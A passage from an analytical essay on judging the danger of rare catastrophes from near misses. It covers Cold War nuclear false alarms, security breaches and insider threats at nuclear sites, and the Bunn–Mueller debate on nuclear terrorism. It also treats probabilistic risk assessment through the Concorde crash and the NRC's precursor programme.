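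If the colleague whose shift Petrov was covering had been at the desk and had confirmed the attack, the General Staff would still have had to validate the alarm and set up a conference call, probably with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they had decided to act, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but launched nothing. In peacetime, the forces physically could not carry out a launch order without this command. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally in the form of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which would not have occurred.

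Several of these barriers were not independent, because everyone in the chain relied on the same satellites. The wait for explosions did not depend on them, and no software error could fake an explosion. It would have protected the Soviet Union even if the satellites had reported hundreds of missiles instead of five. Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely and that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov.

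A stronger objection to this conclusion is that the alarm could have come during a severe crisis, when the leaders might already have sent the preliminary command. The system also allowed them to launch on warning alone, and they might not have followed the plan if they believed they had ten minutes to live. Podvig's evidence comes largely from memoirs and interviews, because hardly any Soviet documents on accidents are available. The same barrier may not exist today. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has included reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for using nuclear weapons, although Podvig suspects that the basic procedures haven't changed.

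**Submarine B-59, 1962.** There were far fewer controls to prevent a launch in this case, and B-59 could have fired without any action from Moscow. The Soviet Union kept most of its nuclear weapons of that period in storage, under a separate branch of the defence ministry. But Podvig notes that naval torpedoes were an exception, and that the crew took custody of them when the ship deployed. The weapons did not yet have locks that needed a code from outside.

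Small differences could easily have changed the outcome. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, could have sailed on another of the four boats, where only two officers had to agree if Lewis and Pelopidas are right about the rules. The American plane could have fired a little closer. Ryurik Ketov recalled that someone was blocking the conning-tower stairway. If it had been clear, the submarine might have dived again, and no one could have explained the mistake once it was underwater.

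Only the judgement of a few officers and the torpedo crew remained. They had breathed the same foul air for hours and heard the same explosions, so their judgements were hardly independent. Arkhipov was reportedly the only one of three officers to object at first, and Bennett asks whether the odds of a launch were therefore one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments. The question may rest on a false premise. In Arkhipov's own account there was no argument, and the captain gave no order to dive because he had been blinded by searchlights that nobody had intended as a safeguard.

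The historian Svetlana Savranskaya may be right that the submarine never came close to firing. Even then, its safety depended on the captain staying calm, or on someone nearby calming him. Firing a torpedo would not necessarily have led to a wider war. Bennett points out that we do not know how the American commanders would have responded.

### Able Archer and the disputed war scare

The test's first question cannot be settled for the NATO exercise of November 1983, because the answer depends on what Soviet leaders believed, which historians dispute.

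The alarming version of Able Archer is still widespread. Bennett writes that Western leaders did not know how seriously Soviet leaders took the possibility that the exercise was cover for an attack. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) also says that Reagan's rhetoric and exercises such as Able Archer made Soviet leaders genuinely fear American aggression. His article warns against exaggerating threats, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate this one.

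The historian Simon Miles made the revisionist case in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He used records from the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies to argue that officials in those countries and in Moscow did not expect an attack during the exercise. He also argued that later writers turned ordinary intelligence work into a legend. General Danilevich's denial of a war scare fits this account.

Both sides accept that Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert level. Bennett counts a higher nuclear alert caused by a false warning as a "close call". A revisionist can reply that it is normal to take precautions when an opponent practises for war nearby. If Soviet leaders knew it was practice, a more nervous general would probably have changed little, but if they half believed in an attack, one accident during the exercise could have mattered a lot. Allied archives help, but they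 can't show what the few leaders in Moscow thought.

### How close was 1962?

Three of the men who managed the Cuban missile crisis sat in the same meetings and read much the same intelligence, but they disagreed about the danger. Kennedy put the chance of war "between one in three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put the risk of nuclear war at about one in 100. The Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk.

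Kennedy and Bundy may not have been estimating the same thing. Stigler describes Kennedy's figure as the chance of war with the Soviet Union, but Bennett describes it as the chance of nuclear war. A war over Cuba could have stayed conventional, so the chance of war might have been much higher than the chance of nuclear war. Bundy also gave his estimate knowing that the crisis had ended peacefully.

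The two men differed more over how wars begin. If nuclear war needs a decision by a national leader, and both leaders are desperate to avoid it, the risk looks tiny. Schelling reasoned this way in 1962. Katzenstein reports that Schelling expected Khrushchev to suffer a humiliating defeat and could not understand why the White House was so anxious. Soon afterwards Schelling told the film director Stanley Kubrick that he could think of no plausible path to nuclear war. But if a submarine captain or an anti-aircraft crew can start a nuclear war, the leaders' good sense offers much less protection. Bennett mentions a dozen incidents in the crisis that could have led to unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

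Bennett thinks Kennedy's odds roughly match the danger aboard B-59. But Kennedy had never heard of B-59, so the match is no evidence that he had a good method. Katzenstein distinguishes risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not know everything that might happen. By that standard, the numerical estimates of 1962 expressed people's confidence or dread.

The outcome can't settle the matter. Peace had a 99% chance by Bundy's estimate and a 50% to 67% chance by Kennedy's, so the outcome favours Bundy's estimate over Kennedy's by two to one at most. It is almost no help in judging whether Bundy or Dillon was nearer the truth.

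Kennedy's estimate also makes it harder to cite him as an example of prudence. Stigler argues that the United States could have tolerated the missiles in Cuba, since it later lived with a Soviet arsenal more than ten times the size of the 1962 arsenal. If Stigler is right, Kennedy chose a confrontation he could have avoided, even though he believed the odds of war were as high as even.

### What the archives leave out

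Governments have strong reasons to hide their near misses, and most known cases are American largely because the United States has declassified the most. Bennett adds that Soviet cases are the second most common, and that we know about them from American intelligence and participants' memoirs. He calls the lack of evidence from the other nuclear-armed states one of the biggest gaps in the subject. Pelopidas (2019), in *France*, describes French accidents and close calls and the difficulty of checking official claims about how France controls its weapons.

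Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now public. That may be true, since many veterans talked after 1991, but memoirs and interviews are limited evidence for that conclusion. Some events may have left no record, and Bennett presumes that the operators who nearly caused certain accidents never realised it.

Serious American weapons accidents seem to have become rarer since the Air Force took its bombers off constant alert. Bennett thinks that the improvement may be real, but that recent accidents may still be secret.

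All this makes the known list too short. Retelling, however, exaggerates the cases on it, because a story in which one man saves the world spreads further than one about a validation procedure. The Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 seems to be an example. On the day of the launch, a Russian news agency reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in that region. The agency withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day, Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig doubts this because he finds no disinterested, well-informed source who confirms that anyone activated the briefcases on the day of the launch, and some evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after it. Part of his evidence comes from an oral-history workshop that Pelopidas wrote up. Yet Lewis and Pelopidas write in their study that officers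 brought Yeltsin the briefcase within minutes.

These two distortions do not cancel out. Historians can correct an exaggerated story by going back to the witnesses, but they can't do that for an incident they have never heard of. Fame is also a poor guide to which incidents deserve attention. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East, while showing a senior party official how the system worked, ran training data through the combat computer without telling his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. Podvig gives this incident a few lines. Few people have heard of it, possibly because it has no hero.

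## Theft, sabotage and intrusion at nuclear sites

The earlier near misses arose mostly from faults and misunderstandings. Nuclear security in the narrow sense deals with people who want to defeat the safeguards and can study them first. After a finished weapon, the most dangerous materials they could steal are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent expert group, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Less than 20 kilograms of the uranium could be enough for a bomb.

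### Three protesters at Y-12

Y-12 is a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the US government processes and stores uranium for its weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on 28 July that year, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut their way to the building that holds the uranium, enough for thousands of bombs. They poured blood on the wall, pounded it with hammers and sang.

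The fullest account of what went wrong is *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Energy, which owns the plant. The protesters cut three fences around the building before any guard saw them. The alarms worked and the guards knew about them immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.

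An officer inside the building checked the alarm with a movable camera. The rules didn't allow this, partly because an intruder can see where such a camera is pointing. The camera showed the protesters breaking through, but he didn't notice them. The fixed camera that should have covered the spot had been broken for about six months. Another device would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but one of its features wasn't working. Nobody knew how long that feature had been broken, because routine tests checked only that the device was sending a signal.

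A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work, since workmen often turned up in the dark without warning. The first officer to arrive stayed in his car to answer a phone call and said he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to him and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them take things out of their backpacks.

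The guards had become used to ignoring alarms. The National Academies explain that Y-12 had been told to install a new alarm system and tried to save money by combining it with the old one. The combined system produced about ten times as many false alarms as before. If the number of real intrusions stays the same, that makes any given alarm about a tenth as likely to be real, and a guard who checks each one will find nothing for years. Soviet missile-warning officers also expected their equipment to be wrong, and Podvig counts that habit as a source of safety. It helps prevent people from acting on a false alarm, but at a uranium store the danger is that guards will ignore a real intrusion.

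Managers received a daily list of broken equipment but never assessed the combined effect of the failures on security. They relied on stopgaps, such as sending an officer to look when a camera was out. One company ran the equipment and another ran the guards. The government had dropped an extra barrier from the building's design, which some officials said was done to save money. The guard company had also recently ended the nightly interior patrols.

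None of this showed in the plant's quarterly reports, which were based on the contractors' self-assessments and had given good ratings since at least 2010. In May 2012 a government review found that the systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders, which was true of the alarms, but the review had looked at nothing else. The inspectors concluded that people had more confidence in Y-12's security than it deserved.

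Tests of the guards were not a reliable check either. A month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of a security test in a guard company's patrol car, the day before officers were due to take it. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that many employees had received the test and its answers. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat, though they doubted some of the testimony. In 2004 the Inspector General had found that two guards saw simulations of an exercise before taking part in it. The Inspector General had also heard of similar abuses going back to the mid-1980s. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that three years after the break-in, the plant had spent more than $50 million on improvements and still needed to re-engineer much of the system. POGO is a watchdog group that campaigns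 on such failures, but it was quoting another official audit.

The protesters did not try to enter the building or take any uranium, so the break-in does not show whether a thief could have. A thief would still have had to get through the wall and past armed guards. But the protesters were amateurs who made a lot of noise, and they had no apparent way of knowing which camera was broken, though someone who worked there might have known.

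### Pelindaba, Doel and Minot

In November 2007 two groups of armed men attacked Pelindaba, a South African site that held hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. One group got through a 10,000-volt fence, reached the emergency control centre and shot an employee. They spent about 45 minutes inside the site and escaped. Guards drove off the second group. Many observers suspected inside help because the men got past the fence and its alarms so easily. The attackers didn't reach the uranium, and the authorities never publicly established whether they wanted it. The attack could therefore have been a failed attempt to steal material for a bomb or a burglary unrelated to the uranium.

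In August 2014 a saboteur at Doel, a Belgian nuclear power station, opened a valve and drained the lubricating oil from a turbine, which overheated. The reactor stayed shut for more than four months. The turbine was outside the nuclear part of the plant, so the sabotage released no radioactivity. Investigators suspected an insider but never identified one, so the saboteur may have gone on working there.

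In August 2007, airmen at Minot, an air base in North Dakota, loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without noticing that the missiles still carried nuclear warheads, and the bomber flew them to Louisiana. Several people who should have checked the missiles didn't. About 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads had left their bunker, and during that time they did not have the guards that nuclear weapons require. Nobody was trying to steal them, but staff at Minot did not report them missing and presumably would not have reported a theft any sooner.

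### What the IAEA's database covers

The best international record of such losses is the Incident and Trafficking Database, which the IAEA has run since 1995. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives the latest total, 4,626 incidents reported by states from 1993 to 2025. The IAEA classes 359 of them as probably connected with trafficking or malicious use and 68% as probably unconnected. For the other 24%, the reports don't contain enough information to tell. The number of incidents with a criminal purpose could therefore range from about 360 to nearly 1,500.

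Only 14% of these incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Many of the others involved radioactive sources from hospitals and factories, which can make people ill but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Nearly 70% of the thefts reported in the past decade happened during legal transport, and in more than half of those the material is still missing. Some thieves may have wanted only the van or the scrap metal.

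The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* includes failed attempts, lost material, discoveries of uncontrolled material, and frauds in which the seller passes off something harmless as radioactive. But an incident has to involve material outside regulatory control or an attempt to obtain some. A break-in by protesters who leave the uranium alone and the sabotage of a turbine both seem to fall outside that definition.

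States also choose what to report. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), joining the programme does not oblige a state to report anything. The programme encourages states to send information within 24 hours, but they rarely do. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives 236 incidents for 2025, up from 147 in 2024, an increase the IAEA attributed to states reporting older events. Those 236 came from 34 of the 145 participating states.

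The trend is also hard to interpret. Incidents with nuclear material have declined over the long term, while those with other radioactive material have increased. The IAEA links both trends partly to better detection and reporting. A country that puts radiation detectors at its borders and scrapyards will find more stray material, so its record will look worse.

### Why "no incidents here" is weak evidence

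A state or site may have no incidents on record because there were no attempts, because nobody noticed a theft, or because someone noticed a theft and kept quiet about it.

Suppose that a site detects each theft with a probability of 0.5, and that detecting one theft doesn't affect its chance of detecting another. The chance that three thefts leave no trace is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5%. A clean record is thus eight times as likely if there have been no thefts as it is if there have been three. That is fairly good evidence against three thefts. Against a single theft it is much weaker, since the site would miss one half the time, and a single theft could be enough for a bomb.

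Now suppose that the site reports only half of the thefts it detects. Each theft then has a one in four chance of appearing on the published record, and the chance that none of the three appears is 0.75³, or 42%. A record showing no thefts is therefore only 2.4 times as likely if none occurred as if three did.

The assumption that the detections are independent is also doubtful. If the same employee steals material three times by the same method, whatever hid the first theft will probably hide the others. In the extreme case, the site either catches all three or misses all three, and the chance of missing all three is back to 50% even if the site reports everything it finds.

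There is some evidence that sites do miss thefts. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan write that in the known thefts of nuclear material where nobody knows how the theft happened, the thief took loose material covertly and no one noticed it was missing. We know about those thefts only because they came to light in some other way. A thief who hid the material well, or sold it to a careful buyer, would have left nothing to find.

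The same problem affects the evidence on smuggling. Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon have involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994. The IAEA says that most traffickers are opportunists with few resources and little technical skill, but that describes the traffickers who were caught, and more competent ones would be harder to catch. The number of successful sales is unknown.

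### Why organisations don't suspect their own staff

Insiders took part in every nuclear theft whose method is known. One of them, Leonid Smirnov, had been a trusted employee for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant at Podolsk in Russia in 1992. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, which is potentially enough for a bomb and about 1/67,000 of the world's present stock.

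Insiders have also carried out many of the known acts of sabotage. In 1982 an insider set off explosives on the steel lid of a reactor at Koeberg in South Africa, before the plant started up. Bunn and Sagan write that many such incidents, including this one, appear to have been meant to send management a message rather than to spread radioactivity, but someone with worse intentions could use the same access.

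Bunn and Sagan drew on cases from banks, armies, intelligence agencies and other fields to explain why organisations find it so hard to take insider threats seriously. Casinos and diamond mines assume that some of their employees will steal, whereas nuclear organisations tend to see their staff as a carefully chosen elite. Managers who constantly praise their staff's loyalty come to believe that insiders are a problem only for other organisations. When Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, received death threats in 1984, her security service reorganised to stop an attack from outside, but two of her own bodyguards killed her.

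Background checks add to this confidence more than they should. Many insiders turn to crime only after years in the job, so there was nothing to find when they applied. An honest employee can also be coerced. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland took two bank managers' families hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. The bank required two managers to open the vault together, but this didn't prevent the theft because both were under the same threat.

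Colleagues often see warning signs and say nothing. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow workers, "We are brothers in the union, but if a holy war comes, look out." Apparently none of them reported it. Yemen arrested him in 2010 on suspicion of involvement with al-Qaeda. Workers who report a colleague make trouble for themselves, and a manager can pass a difficult employee on to somebody else by writing a good reference.

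Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. Because the study looked only at saboteurs, the figure doesn't show that most sabotage is preventable. Suppose one employee in 10,000 will commit sabotage and one honest employee in ten worries a colleague at some point. For every saboteur who worries a colleague, about 1,000 honest employees would too. Security staff would then face much the same problem as the guards at Y-12, because nearly every warning they followed up would be false.

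Organisations that accept the insider threat still tend to imagine it too narrowly. When Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none considered a group of insiders one. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database of thefts and attacks in other fields. Adding guards does not necessarily help, since guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Nuclear operators routinely tell each other about safety failures, but Bunn and Sagan found no similar sharing of security failures, so each site mostly has to learn from its own mistakes.

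### Opponents who learn

Many people in nuclear security trained as safety engineers, and Bunn and Sagan think this can mislead them. Engineers design against accidental hazards such as earthquakes and worn valves, but a thief deliberately looks for the weakest point, and an insider has years to find it.

Bunn saw an example at a Russian institute in the mid-2000s. Staff leaving the vault had to pass an American radiation detector and then a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays a neighbouring building made medical isotopes and released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff turned it off. The American detector was therefore working on 80% of days in a five-day week, but everyone who worked there knew about Thursdays, so it would have offered no protection against an insider who planned ahead.

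Test results and past performance measure how well a safeguard works against the challenges it has met, but an opponent can choose a different one. One study found that all 120 types of tamper-evident seal it examined could be defeated without being detected by the usual inspections, in about five minutes on average. A site could use such seals for decades and see no sign of tampering, but nobody could infer from that record whether the seals would expose an attempt. An insider may even be able to check whether he is under suspicion, as Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, did by searching the bureau's database for his own name.

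The hazard may also change as attackers and sites learn, which undermines the assumption that it is constant. A publicised break-in may show other groups that a site is vulnerable, or it may lead the site to repair its defences. Visible guards may deter attempts and so partly explain years without one. If so, a manager who dismissed the guards because those years seemed to prove them unnecessary would make future attempts more likely.

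### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

The debate over a terrorist nuclear bomb involves the same uncertainty. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) breaks the danger into steps, starting with the number of groups that might plausibly try and how often each would make an attempt. A group could try to get a weapon or material by breaking in, using insiders, buying on the black market or receiving it from a willing state, and each route has its own chance of success. The group must then make a working bomb and deliver it. Multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding the results gives the annual risk.

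Bunn chose the inputs by judgement, as an illustration, and got a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, or about 3.4% a year. Many combinations of inputs would give a similar result. For example, there might be one attempt every two years, with a 20% chance of obtaining the material, a 50% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering it. Each attempt would then have a 7% chance of success, and the annual risk would be about 3.5%.

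The American political scientist John Mueller reached a very different answer in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), which lists 20 hurdles that a terrorist group would have to clear. These include finding a poorly guarded source of uranium, corrupting insiders who then stay loyal, avoiding fraud and police traps, assembling a skilled team, building the bomb in secret and smuggling it to its target. If the group had a 50% chance of clearing each hurdle, which Mueller considers generous, its chance of clearing all 20 would be less than one in a million. Even a hundred attempts would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one success.

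Both men multiply probabilities, so their dispute is about how hard the steps are and how closely they are connected. A group would need an average chance of about 88% at each of Mueller's 20 hurdles to reach the 7% chance of success in the example above. That is too high for a random group of extremists. But the hurdles aren't independent. A group that has already corrupted the right insiders and escaped with real uranium has shown skill and discipline, so its chances at the next hurdle are better than they first looked. It can also choose the easiest source, and may be able to retry a step that fails. Mueller's calculation leaves this out, so it probably puts the risk much too low.

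Bunn's inputs have the opposite weakness. A 50% or 70% chance may seem reasonable for a step considered separately if one doesn't imagine everything that could go wrong within that step. Bunn treats building a bomb as one step, while Mueller divides it into several hurdles. The known attempts offer some support for Mueller, since Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both wanted nuclear weapons and neither obtained one. But if each group made one attempt with a 7% chance of success, there would be an 86% chance that both failed.

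If Bunn's rate had held since 2006, the chance of 20 years without a nuclear terrorist attack would be about 50%. On Mueller's estimate, it would be almost 100%. The absence of an attack therefore favours Mueller's estimate by about two to one, which would hardly change the view of anyone with a good reason to prefer Bunn's. By the usual zero-event calculation, a 20-year record without an attack can exclude only annual risks above about 14%.

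Mueller thinks the absence of nuclear terrorist attacks is to be expected because they are so difficult to carry out, and that it would probably continue even if some sites stayed badly guarded. Bunn can attribute it partly to better security. The National Academies report that international efforts, including the nuclear security summits of 2010–2016, have strengthened protection around the world and removed all weapons-usable material from many countries. In a model like Bunn's, halving the chance that terrorists get material halves the risk. This is a fair defence of his estimate, but it makes the estimate hard to test, because he could explain any decade without an attack in the same way.

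Better evidence would have to come from the individual steps, and the first is the easiest to observe. The thefts in Russia show that insiders could obtain weapons-usable uranium in the 1990s. The lack of any kilogram-sized seizure since 1994 may mean such thefts have become rarer, as both Bunn and Mueller would hope. The National Academies add that sellers who really have such material are rare, as are genuine buyers. With so few deals, even a police force that caught most smugglers might go decades without a case.

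## How engineers turn near misses into probabilities

Bunn and Mueller both split nuclear terrorism into steps and multiply the probabilities, and they disagree so widely because there is little data on most of the steps. Engineers use the same method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for aircraft and power stations, where the early steps happen often enough to count. It estimates the probability of a disaster by combining the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. An accident chain is the sequence of steps that must all occur for a fault to become a disaster, and a precursor is an event that completes only some of those steps.

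The method suits rare disasters because a record with no disasters may still contain many precursors. Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but he thinks we should also look at how the coin landed. A coin that teetered on its edge before falling is less reassuring than one that fell flat at once.

### The Concorde

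The Concorde, a supersonic airliner flown by Air France and British Airways, had no fatal accident until 25 July 2000, when one caught fire while taking off from Paris and crashed minutes later, killing everyone on board. Hellman cites a newspaper's remark that this single crash turned the Concorde from statistically the safest aircraft in the world into the most dangerous. The statistics could change so much because Concordes had made so few flights.

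Hellman describes the crash as a chain of four steps:

1. A tyre burst after hitting debris on the runway.
2. The burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank.
3. The leaking fuel caught fire.
4. The fire brought the aircraft down.

The chance of a crash by this route on any one flight is

P(tyre bursts) × P(tank leaks | tyre bursts) × P(fire | leak) × P(crash | fire)

where the upright bar means "given that". A full assessment would do the same for every other route to a crash and combine the results. The Concorde had several other possible routes, since the aircraft had developed cracks in their wings and had lost pieces of their rudders in flight.

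Before 2000, many Concordes had reached the first step, but none had gone past the second. Hellman reports that Concorde tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of subsonic fleets, and that more than 10% of the failures pierced a fuel tank. Analysts could have based their first estimates for the last two steps on fires in subsonic airliners and supersonic military jets, then adjusted them for the Concorde's airflow and sources of ignition. Hellman thinks such an assessment might well have grounded the aircraft before the crash.

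After the Concorde crash, the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) searched the archives of the airlines, manufacturers and regulators. Its report, *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse*, lists 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, 22 of them during take-off. Six of the 57, or 10.5%, led to a hole in a fuel tank, and none led to a fire. Another 21 tyre events each appear in only one source, with no mention of tank damage. Including them lowers the proportion to 7.7%, which is still high for damage that releases fuel near hot engines.

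After six leaks without a fire, Laplace's rule would put the chance of a fire at the next leak at one in eight, and the 95% upper limit would be 39%. So nobody could have ruled out a fire from the record alone.

Engineers had studied this chain of events more than twenty years earlier. In June 1979 a Concorde took off from Washington with a flat tyre. BEA's *Incident to the Concorde registered F-BVFC operated by Air France* describes how that tyre disintegrated and the one beside it then failed. Debris punctured three tanks, and fuel leaked out at 4 kilograms a second until the crew landed 24 minutes later. The manufacturer, Aerospatiale, concluded that burst tyres were more likely and more harmful than the aircraft's certification had allowed for. But it judged the fire risk to be limited, partly because the holes were small and the leak was slow.

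Regulators then ordered a system to detect under-inflated tyres, an inspection of the wheels and tyres before each take-off, and stronger tyres. After trials, engineers decided that the undersides of the wings needed no extra protection. The changes seem to have fixed the intended fault. In later tyre bursts that led to a punctured tank, the BEA found that the holes came from debris other than the tyre, such as parts of a deflector or a door mechanism.

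In 2000 a metal strip that had fallen off another airliner five minutes earlier cut one of Concorde's tyres. A piece of the tyre weighing about 4.5 kilograms struck the underside of a fuel tank that was almost full. In the BEA's most likely scenario, the blow pushed fuel against another part of the tank and forced a panel out from the inside. Fuel poured out at around 60 kilograms a second, 15 times the rate of the leak at Washington. None of the earlier events had ruptured a tank, and the investigators could not reproduce the rupture with the test equipment they had.

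An assessment made in 1999 would therefore have had the right four steps but quite possibly the wrong number for the third. The six known leaks were evidence about what happens when fuel escapes through small holes, but they provided little evidence about what happens when a tank loses a panel 30 centimetres across, even though both count as "the tank leaks". I don't think we can be confident that the assessment would have grounded the aircraft.

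Hellman makes a stronger argument when he says that the tyre failures deserved more attention whether or not anyone had estimated the overall risk. Each time a tyre burst, further faults could have followed, including ones that nobody had thought of.

### Scoring near misses at nuclear power stations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power stations, scores each near miss through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to a 1978 review of an early study of reactor risk. The reviewers recommended that analysts study near misses, or "precursors", as they appeared. In 1979 part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, and an official inquiry called for a systematic study of operating experience across the industry. The NRC set up the programme in response.

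The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor at the new Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor Devanney, in *A Little Background*, calls nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse was building up to full power when, according to BTW Media, a disturbance in the plant's water supply caused a relief valve to open and stick. The pressure around the core fell, but the operators saw the water level on their instruments rise and interrupted the emergency water supply before they had closed off the leak. The core survived the incident. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators there misread the same combination of falling pressure and rising level.

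The programme tries to measure the risk of damage to the reactor core. When something upsets a running reactor, as at Davis-Besse in 1977, analysts calculate the conditional core-damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core, given everything that had already failed. They use a computer model of that plant, mark the broken equipment as failed and leave the remaining safeguards with their usual chances of failure.

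Suppose, for illustration, that a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and the operators then have a 1% chance of not restoring power in time, the score is

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. That is too low if the same fault could disable both generators, because the two barriers are then not independent.

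Sometimes a safeguard is missing but nothing has happened that would require it. In 2002, for example, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. For a fault of this type, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it existed. A generator that has been broken for three months therefore scores higher than one broken for a day.

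An event normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls a precursor "important" if it scores at least 1 in 10,000 and "significant" if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress. For events that upset a running reactor, the minimum score can be higher, depending on the plant. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant shut down the reactor and cut the outside power to some of its safety equipment. The event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor.

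*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports that the first screening removed 141 of the 165 event reports for 2024. The program identified ten precursors for the year, including one for which the plant had filed no report. One event that didn't qualify was at Watts Bar, where an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled a cooling system while its backup was down for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later.

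The programme found 74 precursors in the decade from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since it began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two contributed about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

The accuracy of the scores depends on the plant models, which can't include a mechanism that nobody has thought of. The programme also leaves out security reports, which is probably sensible, because intruders choose which safeguards to defeat.

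### What a count of near misses adds

No one has a model of nuclear war comparable to the NRC's model of a power station, so the obvious substitute is to count the near misses. Suppose that there were n near misses in T years and none escalated. Near misses then happened n/T times a year on average. The chance that a near miss, once begun, goes on to the disaster is its escalation probability. Laplace's rule, applied to near misses instead of years, estimates it as 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the two gives a simple estimate of the annual probability of nuclear war:

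(n/T) × 1/(n + 2)

With T at 81 years, the results are as follows.

| Near misses since 1945 | Near misses per year | Estimated escalation probability | Annual probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 60 | 0.74 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 3.7 | 0.3% | 1.2% |

After the first few incidents, adding more to the list hardly changes the result, because each extra near miss raises the estimated frequency but lowers the estimated chance of escalation by nearly as much. For very long lists the result approaches 1/81, or 1.2%, which is almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives from the number of years without a catastrophe alone. Using the Jeffreys prior instead would roughly halve the estimate for the longer lists, a bigger change than fifty extra incidents would make.

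The same arithmetic applies to accidents with the weapons themselves. Drollette's *Introduction* to an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* gives the official American count of serious accidents as 32, and reports Eric Schlosser's view that the real number is probably in the hundreds. Increasing n from 32 to 300 raises the formula's estimated probability of an accidental nuclear explosion from 1.16% to 1.23% a year. Neither estimate is very reliable, since many of the early bombs could not have exploded. But discovering hundreds more accidents would not, by itself, justify raising the estimate much.

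A longer list of near misses would imply more danger if we knew the escalation probability from some other source. If it were 1% for every near miss, ten near misses in 81 years would imply an annual risk of 0.12%, and sixty would imply 0.74%. But when the list is our only evidence about escalation, a longer list also makes each incident look less dangerous, because none led to nuclear war.

Others see each near miss that ended safely as further proof that de-escalation works. This is a fair conclusion about individual incidents, because the 95% upper limit on the probability that a near miss escalates falls from 26% after ten near misses without a war to 5% after sixty. But sixty near misses also mean that the world ran the risk six times as often as ten would. A driver who learns that he has run 60 red lights without a crash, not ten as he thought, can conclude that each one was less dangerous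 than he had feared, but not that he is a safer driver.

A count of near misses is more useful for detecting changes in risk, which the number of quiet years can't reveal. Suppose there have been 60 near misses since 1945, giving an estimated probability of 1.6% that any one near miss escalates. If five occur next year, the risk for that year would be about 8%, compared with 1.2% in an average year. This assumes that the new incidents are as dangerous as the old ones and that the increase isn't due to governments disclosing more of them.

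### Why closeness matters more

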